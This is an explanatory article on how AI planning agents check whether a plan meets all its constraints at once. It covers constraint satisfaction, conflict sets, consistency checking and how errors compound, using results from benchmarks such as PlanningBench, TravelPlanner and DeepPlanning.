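# Training AI Agents to Check That a Plan Meets All Its Constraints Together

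## What it means for a plan to be jointly feasible

A plan is jointly feasible if it meets all its hard constraints at once. An AI agent is a language model that calls tools or acts in an environment over several steps. People ask agents to plan trips, fill calendars and assign jobs to machines, and agents often return plans that meet most of the constraints individually but break them in combination. For example, a flight, a hotel and a rental car may each cost less than the budget but together exceed it. Agents also return plans even when no plan could meet all the constraints.

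A hard constraint is a requirement that a plan must meet to be usable, while a preference only makes one usable plan better than another. The limit on a company card is a hard constraint and a wish for a morning flight is usually a preference, but everyday language often doesn't make clear which is meant ("I'd like to be home by Friday"). An agent that reads a hard constraint as a preference may return a plan that its user cannot use. If it reads a preference as a hard constraint, it may report that no plan exists when a usable one does. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*'s formal definition, a hard constraint specifies the legal combinations of values for some set of variables, and preferences are separate soft constraints to optimise.

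### Three meetings in one room

Computer scientists call a request of this kind a constraint satisfaction problem. Mackworth (1977), in *Consistency in Networks of Relations*, described such a problem as a set of variables, each with a domain of values that it may take, and a set of conditions that the values "must simultaneously satisfy". In a planning request the variables are the open choices (which flight, which room, what start time), and a plan fixes a value for each. If Fⱼ is the set of plans that meet the j-th constraint taken alone, the feasible set of a request with m constraints is

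F = F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₘ

A plan is jointly feasible if it lies in F. A request is jointly feasible if F contains at least one plan, and infeasible if F is empty. F can be empty even when every Fⱼ is large.

Suppose that three one-hour meetings, A, B and C, need the same room between 9:00 and 11:00. The variables are the three start times. One constraint requires all the meetings to fall inside the window, and three more forbid overlap between A and B, B and C, and A and C. Any two of the meetings fit, one at 9:00 and the other at 10:00, but all three need three hours and the room is available for only two. If meetings start on the hour, there are 2³ = 8 candidate schedules, and every one puts at least two meetings in the same slot. Extending the window to 12:00 makes the plan feasible. There are then 27 on-the-hour schedules, and six of them are feasible, one for each order of the meetings.

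The four constraints of the 11:00 version form a minimal conflict set, because no schedule meets them all but dropping any one makes the rest satisfiable. Without the window, the third meeting moves to 11:00. Without the rule that A and B must not overlap, those two share the 9:00 slot and C takes 10:00. If the organiser also wants a projector and the room has one, that fifth constraint is not part of the conflict set, because the other four still conflict without it. A minimal conflict set therefore identifies a group of requirements of which at least one must be relaxed.

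A minimal conflict set does not always show how much of a request must change. If a fourth meeting, D, is added to the same two hours, each of the four possible trios produces its own minimal conflict set. Cancelling D resolves three of these but leaves the original one. An agent that stops after resolving one conflict may therefore still have an infeasible request.

### A broken plan and an impossible request

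In the 12:00 version, a schedule that puts A at 9:00 and both B and C at 10:00 is a broken plan for a feasible request, and moving C to 11:00 repairs it. In the 11:00 version, the same schedule is a false plan, meaning a plan offered where none can exist, and moving C only causes a different collision. The correct answer is that the three meetings do not fit, preferably with the conflict set, so that the organiser can choose between a longer window and a second room.

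The schedule meets three of the four constraints in both versions, so a score that averages over individual constraints is 75% for each and doesn't distinguish them. A check that reports only "B and C overlap" doesn't distinguish them either. An agent that responds to every such report by trying again will eventually succeed on the 12:00 version, but on the 11:00 version it will keep trying until its budget runs out.

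Agents can also wrongly claim that a task has no valid plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, call this error a false abstention and a correct claim of this kind a detection. Under their definitions, an agent succeeds on a solvable task only by producing a valid plan, and on an unsolvable task only by declaring it unsolvable. The four models they tested, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, correctly declared a task unsolvable in under 10% of episodes.

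### Checking a plan, finding one, and ruling all of them out

The remedies for these failures depend on an asymmetry between three jobs.

Checking a given plan is usually quick, as in resource-constrained project scheduling, which generalises the meeting room example. Jain and Wetter (2025) define this problem in *R-ConstraintBench*. Each task i has a duration pᵢ and needs an amount qᵢᵣ of resource r, and a schedule assigns it a start time sᵢ. If task i must precede task j, then sⱼ ≥ sᵢ + pᵢ. At every time t, the tasks running must together need no more of each resource r than its capacity cᵣ(t). The meetings are the case with three tasks of duration one and a single resource, the room, whose capacity is one inside the window and zero outside it. A program can check a schedule by testing each inequality and reporting those that fail, without any search.

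Finding a schedule can be far harder, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and that every other problem with this property can be efficiently translated into it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of these problems, but nobody has found one. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, informally states the open question as whether "everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable".

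The difficulty comes from particular kinds of constraint acting together. Jain and Wetter point out that with precedence rules alone, any ordering that follows them is a solution, and an algorithm can find one in linear time. That method no longer suffices when there are also limited resources, deadlines and periods of downtime. Scheduling three meetings is still trivial, since NP-completeness describes how the worst cases grow. Mackworth noted in 1977 that if a program's running time is proportional to kⁿ for n variables, doubling the computing power lets it handle only ln 2 / ln k more variables. With ten possible start times per meeting, doubling the power adds about a third of a meeting.

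A recent theoretical result has not changed this in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm can solve satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem, in less than exponential time. OpenAI reported verifying the result in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If the hypothesis is false, arguments that planning must take exponential time can no longer rely on it. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer's memory.

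The third job is to show that no plan exists. Failed schedules for the three meetings don't prove this as long as an untried one might work. Proving it takes either an exhaustive search of all eight on-the-hour schedules or an argument that rules them all out, such as that three hours of meetings cannot fit into two. Jain and Wetter faced this job when they built their benchmark. To guarantee that every test problem had a solution, they ran each one through a solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of formal constraints, and discarded those for which it found no valid schedule. They needed only the simple verifier to check the models' answers afterwards.

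Researchers in automated planning have worked on making such negative answers checkable. They use certificates, which are proofs that a small independent program can verify without repeating the search. A certificate of unsatisfiability applies to a set of constraints, and a certificate of unsolvability applies to a planning problem. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) write in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that a plan is usually short and is its own certificate, since anyone can execute its steps and see whether they reach the goal. By contrast, a certificate of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the worst case, although careful designs keep it short for large classes of problems.

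One common way to show that no plan works is to use an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that no action can destroy. Suppose an agent must book three meetings, one at a time, into on-the-hour slots, and only two slots are free. Each booking uses one free slot, so the number of meetings booked plus the number of free slots is always 2. Booking all three meetings would therefore require minus one free slots, which is impossible. Checking this argument means confirming that the sum is 2 at the start, that a booking doesn't change it, and that the goal is incompatible with it. These three small steps are enough however many sequences of bookings there are. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) uses the same three steps to certify that no plan costs less than a given bound. An agent would need this kind of guarantee before telling a traveller that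 no trip fits the budget.

A certificate applies to the formal problem, so it proves that the user's request is impossible only if the request was translated correctly into formal terms. Wang and Abdulaziz considered that step risky enough to verify their own translation with a theorem prover. A proof may also be of little help to the person who made the request. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) objects that certificates don't help people understand why a problem has no solution, and mentions earlier work that builds explanations from irreducible infeasible sets, another name for minimal conflict sets. Certificates and conflict sets complement each other, because a conflict set identifies the clashing requirements but doesn't prove that they clash. Showing that the set is *minimal* is easier, because one working plan for each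 dropped constraint is enough.

### Local and global consistency

Long before language models, researchers studied how the parts of a solution can fit separately but not all together. Bessiere (2020) traces the field to a 1974 paper by Ugo Montanari, which first defined constraint networks formally, and to later work by Alan Mackworth and Eugene Freuder. They were partly trying to save computation. A program that tries values one after another and backs up at each failure tends to run into the same small contradiction repeatedly, so Mackworth proposed removing local contradictions before the search begins.

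Arc consistency is the weakest check that compares variables. It requires that, for every value of one variable, each neighbouring variable has a compatible value. The 11:00 version of the meetings passes. If A is at 9:00, B can be at 10:00, and the same holds for every other pair and slot, so the check removes nothing even though the request is impossible. Path consistency checks triples. When A is at 9:00 and B is at 10:00, no slot is left for C, so the check deletes that pair. It deletes "A at 10:00, B at 9:00" for the same reason. No combination of A and B remains, which proves that the request is infeasible.

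*From local to global consistency* (Dechter, 1992) examines how many variables must be checked together to ensure that a partial plan can be completed. A partial plan is locally consistent if it breaks no constraint among the variables it has fixed so far. A network of constraints is globally consistent if every locally consistent partial plan extends to a full solution, so a planner can fix variables one at a time without reaching a dead end. Dechter proved that when each constraint involves two variables and each variable has k possible values, consistency among all groups of up to k + 1 variables guarantees global consistency. Checking smaller groups is not enough in general. For example, if meetings cannot overlap, any k one-hour meetings fit into k one-hour slots, but k + 1 meetings do not. The group size a planner has to check therefore grows with the number of possible values, and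 the computation required grows steeply.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves a related result about checking constraints in small groups. For every number k, there is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together even though any k of them can. The smallest example has three yes-or-no variables with A = B, B = C and A ≠ C. Longer versions arrange more variables in a ring, where each link requires two neighbours to be the same or different and an odd number of links require them to be different. If any one link is removed, the rest can be satisfied, but all the links together would require each variable to differ from itself.

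This is consistent with Dechter's theorem, which implies that groups of three suffice for variables with two values. Dechter's method records each implied constraint (from A = B and B = C it follows that A = C) and uses it in the next step, so the ring shrinks until the contradiction shows. A reviewer who inspects small groups of the original constraints and records nothing will never find the contradiction. Heng notes that even with such records, no fixed group size is enough for some larger parity puzzles.

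A problem that needs a global check can still be computationally easy. Counting the "different" links in one pass shows whether the ring is feasible, and adding up the hours shows whether the meetings fit. For some requests, pairwise checks are enough. Suppose several people, each free for one unbroken stretch of the day, want a single common meeting. If every two of them share a possible start time, then all of them do. This is the one-dimensional case of Helly's theorem, which Heng cites as an exception. Whether an agent can safely check its plan piece by piece depends on the structure of the request.

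That holds for feasible requests too. With on-the-hour starts, the 12:00 version of the three meetings is globally consistent in Dechter's sense, so an agent can book the meetings in any order, into any free slot, without getting stuck. If meetings can also start at half past, the agent can book A for 9:30. That booking breaks no constraint, but it leaves half an hour before the meeting and an hour and a half after it, which is room for only one of the other two.

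## Why steps that are each correct add up to a failed plan

A small error rate on single constraints becomes a large error rate on whole plans. If an agent meets each of k constraints with probability p, and its errors are independent, it meets all of them with probability pᵏ. At p = 0.92, the agent meets all the constraints in about 61% of plans with six constraints and 37% of plans with twelve. To meet all the constraints in 90% of plans, it would need to meet each one about 98.3% of the time when there are six, and 99.1% when there are twelve.

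An agent's constraint-level rate is the average share of constraints that its plans meet, and its complete-plan rate is the share of tasks on which its plan meets every constraint. The formula links the two only if errors are independent. Without that assumption, an agent with a constraint-level rate of 92% on six constraints can have a complete-plan rate anywhere from 52% to 92%. The rate is 52% if no plan breaks more than one constraint, because the errors are then spread over as many plans as possible, and 92% if every failed plan breaks all six.

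### When errors are not independent

Success on one step can make the next one easier. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of models have to work out how to communicate before they can cut the right wires, teams succeeded 79% of the time when the task required one cut. At that rate, five independent cuts would all succeed 31% of the time. Teams succeeded on five-cut tasks 52% of the time because a team that has a working protocol can reuse it.

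Constraints can also lower each other's success rates. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models writing tasks with up to ten compatible instructions and coding tasks with up to six, and used programs to check the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a maximum line length in 97% of cases when that was the only style instruction, but in 2% when there were five others. Multiplying the success rates for instructions given one at a time therefore produced estimates that differed from the actual rate of following every instruction by 15 to 34 percentage points on average. The product was a good estimate, off by only 1 to 5 points, when the rates came from prompts with the full set of instructions.

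Some pairs of constraints interfere with each other. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested 216 pairs of instructions that a response could satisfy together. They estimate that 12% of the pairs failed significantly more often than expected from each instruction's individual failure rate, though this figure lies just outside their own confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. One model answered in JSON, a structured data format, which broke four other instructions at once.

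Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found much weaker links across 15 models and 601 pairs of text constraints. The average correlation between failures was 0.067, where 1 means that two constraints always fail together. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences. Plans also have many features that several constraints depend on. For example, a late arrival can break both a check-in deadline and a dinner reservation, which concentrates the errors in fewer plans.

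Averaging over several models can make meeting every constraint look rarer than it is. With eight constraints, Vasileva's models met 40.7% of the individual constraints and all eight in 5.7% of responses, although 0.407⁸ is under 0.1%. This is probably mainly because the models differ so much in strength. If one model meets each constraint with probability 0.9 and another meets none, their average is 0.45, and 0.45⁸ is about 0.2%. But the first model completes 0.9⁸, or 43%, of its tasks, so the two together complete over 21%.

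### What PlanningBench measured

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a test on actual plans. Its evaluation set, released in May 2026, has 467 tasks such as exam timetables, staff rosters and delivery routes. Each prompt contains all the information needed, so an agent cannot fail because it missed a search. Each task has a checklist, and a plan is complete only if it meets every item.

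GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" setting did best, with a constraint-level rate of 92.35% and a complete-plan rate of 63.17%. These figures fit the formula if k is about 5.77. The predicted complete-plan rates for other models in the table use the same k.

| Model | Constraint-level rate | Complete-plan rate predicted by pᵏ | Measured complete-plan rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-xhigh | 92.35% | 63% (fitted) | 63.17% |
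| GPT-5.4-medium | 90.03% | 55% | 58.09% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.36% | 49% | 53.25% |
| GPT-5.4-high | 84.60% | 38% | 58.56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-thinking | 80.21% | 28% | 37.13% |
| Qwen3-30b-moe | 57.40% | 4% | 12.15% |

The measured rates are all higher than the predictions. Part of the gap could come from differences in checklist length, since weak models can still complete short checklists. But length can't explain why GPT-5.4-high met fewer individual items than GPT-5.4-medium and still completed slightly more plans. If errors were independent and every item equally hard, a lower p would mean fewer complete plans for any mix of lengths. GPT-5.4-high's errors must therefore have fallen in fewer plans. Its failed plans met an average of about 63% of their items, versus 76% for GPT-5.4-medium.

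Longer checklists were harder to complete. GPT-5.4-xhigh's completion rate fell from 63.4% on checklists of two to six items to 40.0% on those with 15 or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 62.1% on single-item checklists to 20.0% on the longest. Gemini's failures on single-item checklists also show that an item is not the same as a constraint, because one item can require a whole schedule to be right. The fitted k is therefore not the number of constraints in a typical task.

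The language model GPT-oss-120b judged the plans against the checklists, so the scores depend on its reliability. Harada and colleagues found that GPT-4o, judging without such checklists, passed 81.5% of responses to five instructions, while the researchers' checking programs passed only 57.4%. PlanningBench's checklists probably reduce this leniency, but its complete-plan rates may still be too high.

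Zhao and colleagues also sorted the failed plans by their main error, leaving out refusals and blank answers. Wrong calculations or assignments made up 60.9% to 83.5% of the failures, depending on the model. Omitted constraints made up 4.2% to 19.9%, and failures to keep track of a changing state made up 5.3% to 11.3%. So in most failures, the main error was not a forgotten constraint. But the largest category is broad, covering errors in arithmetic, timing, allocation and logic. Sorting errors also shows where a plan went wrong, not why. To find the cause, researchers have to change one thing and see whether the results change, and they have done this for only some of the proposed causes.

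### Limits that show only in totals

One of the failed plans in PlanningBench is for a workshop with a single production line. The workshop has six shifts over three days, can make up to 12 batches per shift, and needs 70 batches to fill its orders. If the orders due on the first day are to be finished, there is only enough raw material for 22 batches that day. The other 48 batches must then fill every slot in the remaining four shifts.

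The model scheduled 22 batches on the first day but left one slot empty on the second night, when there was exactly enough material for one more batch, so the last order finished one batch short. No shift exceeded its limit, and the empty slot looks like a mistake only when someone adds up all the shifts. The model reported the missing batch in its list of deliveries but didn't fill the slot.

*DeepPlanning* (2026) gives budget overruns and schedule conflicts as examples of single errors that can invalidate an otherwise compliant plan. These examples come from reading failed plans, so they don't show how many failures shared limits cause. Measuring that would require running the same tasks with and without the limit.

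Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, and performance halved across four reasoning models. If the new constraint had left the rest of the task unchanged, the models would have had to break it about half the time. It may have made the rest of the plan harder by ruling out actions that used to work. Not all of the constraints limited shared resources, so the experiment is stronger evidence for coupling in general than for shared limits as the cause.

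### Early choices that later steps do not revise

In the earlier example, booking meeting A for 9:30 broke no constraint but left room for only one of the other two meetings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that agents make choices like this because they reason step by step. The paper models such an agent as a greedy policy, which in each state s takes the action a with the highest immediate score û(s, a).

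They prove that this policy can do arbitrarily badly. If action a scores higher than action b, the greedy agent takes a, even in an environment built so that a leads to nothing and b leads to a reward of any size. Beam search, which keeps several partial plans instead of one, has the same weakness if it ranks them by the same scores, because it can discard the right first step before any later reward appears. In some environments, simulating one step ahead is enough to find the best plan, while every policy that uses only the immediate scores gets nothing.

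Those results concern worst cases, so Wang and colleagues also tested how models behave in experiments. The agents answered questions by following links in a knowledge graph (a network of facts) that always contained a path to the answer. The researchers kept the model fixed and changed only how it chose its next step. They also identified traps, steps with high immediate scores that led to poor results.

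Agents that chose one step at a time started with a trap in 55.6% of cases and recovered from their first error only 5.4% of the time. Agents with lookahead started with a trap in 23.6% of cases and recovered 22.4% of the time. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the methods performed equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed. This is good experimental evidence that early commitments caused the failures on these tasks.

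It is less clear how far the result extends to bookings and budgets. The main comparison used language models from 2024 and tasks that did not involve plans with many constraints. The paper also assumes that reasoning is greedy, though a reasoning model can compare several complete plans before it answers. In a simulated household, the paper's search method succeeded on 77.8% of tasks and a standard step-by-step agent on 61.3%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, so training may remove much of the weakness without an explicit search.

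Revising a plan also requires knowing what depends on the choice being changed. If a traveller's hotel changes, the agent may have to redo the taxi and dinner bookings but can leave the flight alone. *DeepRewind* (2026) argues that self-critique and tree search don't explicitly track such dependencies, whereas some AI systems of the 1970s did. This argument concerns how the methods work, not how often they fail. There is some evidence that revision helps. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents were substantially more successful when they replanned once after exploring a website.

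### Constraints that have too little influence

A model can have a constraint in its prompt and still write almost the same plan that it would have written without it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, measured this by replacing part of the input with an empty token. Their attribution score is

S = P(next part of the plan | full input) − P(next part of the plan | altered input)

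where both probabilities also take the plan so far as given. A score near zero means that the altered part had almost no influence on what the model wrote next. After the researchers rescaled the scores so that 100 meant a dominant influence, constraints scored below 25 for every model they tested in this way. The influence of the question, which states the goal, also faded as plans grew longer.

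Although this is an experiment on the input, a low score doesn't prove that neglecting the constraints caused the failures, and Xie and colleagues say that the absolute score does not directly determine performance. After training on block-stacking problems, Qwen2-7B solved 45.4% of them with or without the constraints in the prompt, presumably because it had learned the rules. Llama 3.1 70B, which had no such training, fell from 38.8% to 9.8% when the researchers removed the constraints, so it had been using them. All these models are from 2024, and the team could not compute the scores for OpenAI's models.

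Stronger evidence comes from training that changes how much the constraints influence a model's output. *CARL* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a reward for output that changes when the constraints are removed, which raised Qwen3-8B's complete-plan rate on a travel benchmark from 45.0% to 56.1%.

### Constraints that an agent has to look up

An agent can also break a constraint that it never retrieved, such as a hotel's minimum stay. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested the same planning tasks in two forms. The best set-up solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when the prompt described the rules and the starting state, but the best result was only 40.0% when agents had to fetch this information with tools and carry out their actions one at a time.

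The second form need not have been harder, because an agent could have retrieved everything in four calls, written a full plan and then executed it. But agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. About two thirds of the attempts on solvable tasks ended because the agent tried an action that was not allowed.

The researchers' interpretation of the measured drop in performance is "overconfident commitment", meaning that agents start acting before they have a complete plan. They point out that a lack of checking cannot be the whole cause, because the models that planned from the prompt could not check anything and still did better. The experiments covered only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and smaller versions of these, none of which is a reasoning model.

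Newer agents also miss information. In *LifePlanner* (2026), which tests planning with maps and social media posts, agents' score for gathering the necessary evidence fell to 64.6% on one set of tasks. Some agents decided too early and others ran out of tool calls. Even agents that found the evidence often failed to turn it into a plan that met all the constraints, so better searching would solve only part of the problem.

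### Slips in arithmetic and tracking

A step can also look right because the agent has lost track of what its earlier steps changed. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave models the full description and ran their plans through a validator, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action that was impossible at that point. These plans made up 89% of the failures. Another 2.5% to 9% contained only allowed actions but missed the goal. This is firmer evidence of where plans fail than a language model's judgement, because a program checked every action, but it doesn't show why the model made the error.

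Vasileva's experiment gives more direct evidence that tracking becomes harder as constraints accumulate. The success rate for constraints on structure, such as an exact number of sentences, fell twice as fast, relative to its initial level, as the rate for constraints on particular words. Success fell fastest on constraints that a model must track throughout its answer, while including a required word remained easy. A budget is probably closer to the constraints that need continuous tracking, because every booking changes the amount left.

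Asking models to plan before writing made no consistent difference in Vasileva's tests, which suggests that disorganised writing was not the main problem. Reasoning may help more. Harada and colleagues found that reasoning models followed multiple instructions better than comparable models without reasoning, and o3-mini did best at its highest reasoning setting. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 went through the instructions one by one. Even a modest gain in reliability can greatly increase the complete-plan rate. With six independent constraints, raising p from 0.92 to 0.98 increases it from 61% to 89%.

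## Evidence from travel and shopping agents

Unlike in PlanningBench, in travel and shopping benchmarks the agent must find the information it needs. The agent gets a request in everyday language and a set of tools that search a fixed database of flights, hotels, restaurants or products. It can call the tools a limited number of times before submitting a plan. A program then checks the plan against the request and the database, for example by adding up the prices and confirming that every flight exists.

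A failed plan is informative only if the request had a solution, and benchmark developers guarantee this in different ways. For *TravelPlanner*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paid 20 graduate students to write a working plan for each of 1,225 trip requests. For *DeepPlanning*, released in January 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team first chose a trip or a set of products, then added constraints and adjusted the database until exactly one optimal solution remained. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a reference plan for each of its 533 feasible requests, and each plan gets full marks from the benchmark's checking program.

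### What each score counts

All three benchmarks have a complete-plan rate, called final pass rate in TravelPlanner, case accuracy in DeepPlanning and task-perfect rate in TREK. Their partial scores measure different things.

TravelPlanner's constraint-level rate is the number of constraints met across all plans, divided by the number that applied. Xie and colleagues compute it separately for eight "commonsense" rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and for the "hard constraints" that the user states, such as a budget. A plan must meet all the constraints in both groups to pass, even though only one group is called "hard".

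DeepPlanning's partial score for travel is stranger. Its program runs 21 commonsense checks in eight groups, and a plan gets credit for a group only if it passes every check in it. If s is the number of groups passed, and p is 1 if the plan meets all the user's personal requests and 0 otherwise, then

composite score = ½ (s/8 + p)

*HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) shows an itinerary that has a composite score of 93.8% but fails because it includes the same attraction twice. Any plan that meets every personal request and fails one of the eight constraint groups gets this score, since ½ (7/8 + 1) = 93.75%. A plan that misses one personal request cannot score above 50%, even if everything else is right, so the composite score is not the share of constraints that a plan meets.

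| Test | Partial score | What makes a plan complete |
|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | Share of constraints met, for commonsense rules and user constraints separately | It meets every rule and every user constraint |
| DeepPlanning, travel | Average of the share of eight groups passed and an all-or-nothing personal score | It passes all 21 checks and meets every personal request |
| DeepPlanning, shopping | Share of the correct products that are in the cart | The cart matches the one correct cart exactly |
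| TREK | Failure rate for each dimension | It is perfect on every dimension that applies, including needs that the user did not state |

In TravelPlanner and the travel half of DeepPlanning, a language model converts the written itinerary into a structured form before a program checks it, so a conversion error can change the result. TREK's agents submit structured plans directly.

### TravelPlanner since 2024

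TravelPlanner has about four million database entries, most of them flights, and six search tools. Trips last three, five or seven days and cover one to three cities. Easy requests have one traveller and a budget. Harder ones add more people and up to three other constraints, such as a type of cuisine or a ban on flying. Xie and colleagues reset each budget based on the cost of the student's plan, which left fewer feasible plans.

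The best agent in 2024, which used GPT-4-Turbo, completed 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests. It met 63.3% of the commonsense rules but only 10.5% of the user's constraints. Part of the problem was missing information, since the agent recorded an average of 0.8 flight searches for seven-day trips, while the reference plans needed four. When the researchers chose the cities and supplied all the information, GPT-4-Turbo met 80.6% of the commonsense rules and 44.3% of the user's constraints. It still completed only 4.4% of the requests.

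In that easier setting, it kept to the budget in 37.4% of easy requests and 25.1% of hard ones. It never repeated an attraction, even though avoiding repeats also requires comparing choices across the whole trip. So a constraint that spans the whole plan isn't necessarily difficult. A budget may be harder partly because keeping to it can mean giving up something already chosen.

Xie and colleagues also tested a simple program that minimised cost. It met all of the user's constraints in 31.8% of test requests, more than any language model did, but none of its plans succeeded overall because each broke at least one commonsense rule.

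The complete-plan rate has since risen to at least 80.6%. *AutoRefine* (2026), a system that turns records of earlier runs into reusable skills, rules and specialised subagents, completed 145 of 180 requests. It did about equally well at each difficulty level, completing 50 of 60 easy requests, 47 of 60 medium and 48 of 60 hard. Without the skills, it completed 109 of the 180. Systems that hand the constraints to a solver also score far above the original agents.

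Some other recent scores come from easier versions of the task. In *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026), 65.6% of GPT-4o's plans met every requirement, but before the model chose, the set-up removed options that would break the budget or another user constraint. As a result, 93.9% of the plans met all of the user's constraints. The share that met all of the commonsense rules was also 65.6%, so every failed plan must have broken at least one of those rules. The experiment shows how much filtering can help, but it is little evidence of whether GPT-4o can manage a budget itself.

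In the same comparison, a standard step-by-step agent using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, met 78.6% of the commonsense rules and 83.8% of the user's constraints but completed only 7.2% of the plans. With the filtered options, the same model completed 61.7%. ATLAS, a system of several cooperating agents, completed 44.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This table compares different models as well as different methods, because Jeong and colleagues kept each published rival with the model its developers had used. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) takes most of its comparison scores from earlier papers. Its only controlled comparison is with a rival system that uses the same base model, tools and 45 training requests. A difference between two rows in tables like these is good evidence for a method only if both rows use the same model and set-up.

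### Travel plans that are almost right

DeepPlanning requires more detailed plans than TravelPlanner. Its 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, require a minute-by-minute itinerary with itemised costs. To build each task, the Qwen team first picked a route and dates, then added personal requests, such as a flight after 7:00. The team then added obstacles that an agent can discover only by using the tools, such as an attraction that is closed that day or a flight with too few seats. A language model turned the result into a natural request, and human experts reviewed it.

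Even adding up the costs requires attention to how the choices fit together. In *DeepPlanning*'s sample itinerary, three people visit Nanjing for two days. Their hotel costs 441 yuan per room, and they need two rooms, so they pay 882 yuan. They fit in one taxi, so they pay each fare once, but they pay for trains, meals and tickets for each person.

In January 2026, GPT-5.2-high had the highest composite score, 85.8%, but only 35.0% of its travel plans met every personal request and passed every commonsense check. It met every personal request in 83.3% of its plans, so 48.3% gave users everything they asked for but failed at least one commonsense check. Its main weakness was therefore making itineraries work in practice, with consistent times, opening hours and costs.

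A newer model overtook it in the leaderboard update of March 2026. The last column of the table below is derived from the other figures. Complete plans pass all eight groups, so all the lost commonsense points come from the failed plans.

| Model | Commonsense score | Composite score | Complete plans | Groups failed per incomplete plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 86.1% | 83.2% | 61.5% | 2.9 |
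| GPT-5.2-high | 88.5% | 85.8% | 35.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus, no thinking | 83.6% | 81.6% | 26.3% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 79.3% | 75.1% | 22.7% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 67.1% | 62.4% | 5.9% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 54.3% | 42.1% | 0.4% | 3.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower composite score than GPT-5.2-high on *DeepPlanning* but a much higher complete-plan rate. If the eight groups and the personal score were independent, Claude Opus 4.6's averages would imply a complete-plan rate of about 24%, and GPT-5.2-high's would imply 31%. GPT-5.2-high's actual rate is close to that estimate, but Claude Opus 4.6's is far above its own because its errors are concentrated in fewer plans. Its failed plans fall further short, and a few missing or unreadable itineraries could contribute to that. Claude Opus 4.6 is the better choice for a user who wants to follow a plan as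 written, but GPT-5.2-high's failed plans may be easier to repair.

Reasoning usually helped a great deal. GPT-5.2 produced almost no complete travel plans without reasoning, but 35.0% of its plans were complete at the high setting. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 6.7% to 22.7%. Qwen-3.5-Plus was an exception, scoring 26.3% with thinking off and 25.0% with it on. Thorough searching also seems to matter. GPT-5.2-high made about 224 tool calls per travel task, of the 400 allowed.

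The Qwen team also read 80 failed travel plans by Claude Opus 4.5 and labelled their errors. The most common type, with 101 instances, was a failure to fit decisions together, such as overlapping activities or gaps between one day and the next. Another 86 errors conflicted with facts the user hadn't mentioned, such as booking four people on a flight with two seats left. The first category is broad and also includes choosing too many similar restaurants, but the labels are consistent with the scores. Most errors did not violate the user's explicit requests.

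The figure of 61.5% probably understates what the best models can now do, because the March leaderboard does not include later models such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5. Qwen's August 2026 model card for Qwen3.8 compares those two models with its own on about 30 benchmarks, but not on DeepPlanning.

Newer tests of smaller models still show a large gap between partial and complete success. In September 2026 Xiao and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B as an ordinary step-by-step agent. Its composite score was 74.2%, but it completed only 10.4% of the travel plans. Their search method tries several whole plans, scores each one, and records which groups of choices did well together. This method raised Qwen's completion rate to 33.8%, close to GPT-5.2-high's, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 13.4% to 30.4%. Neither model's weights changed, so both could produce many more complete plans than they did in a single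 attempt. The method only works where the agent can undo or simulate its choices, which rules out real bookings that it cannot cancel.

### Shopping carts with one right answer

In DeepPlanning's 120 shopping tasks, an agent must find a set of products with particular features, often at the lowest total price. Coupons make the choices depend on each other. Suppose a customer needs shoes and a shirt, and a coupon takes 50 yuan off orders of at least 300. The cheapest shoes cost 200 yuan and the cheapest shirt costs 90, for a total of 290. A shirt for 110 yuan brings the order to 310, and the coupon reduces it to 260. An agent that picks the cheapest shoes and the cheapest shirt misses the cheapest cart, and if the budget is 270 yuan, it also overspends.

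In the January results, GPT-5.2-high put 84.8% of the correct products in its carts and got 54.2% of the carts exactly right. In March the Qwen team revised several tasks and corrected errors in the answer key, and the model's scores rose to 88.4% and 61.4%. The seven-point rise in exactly correct carts shows how much scores depend on an accurate answer key when a test accepts only one answer per task.

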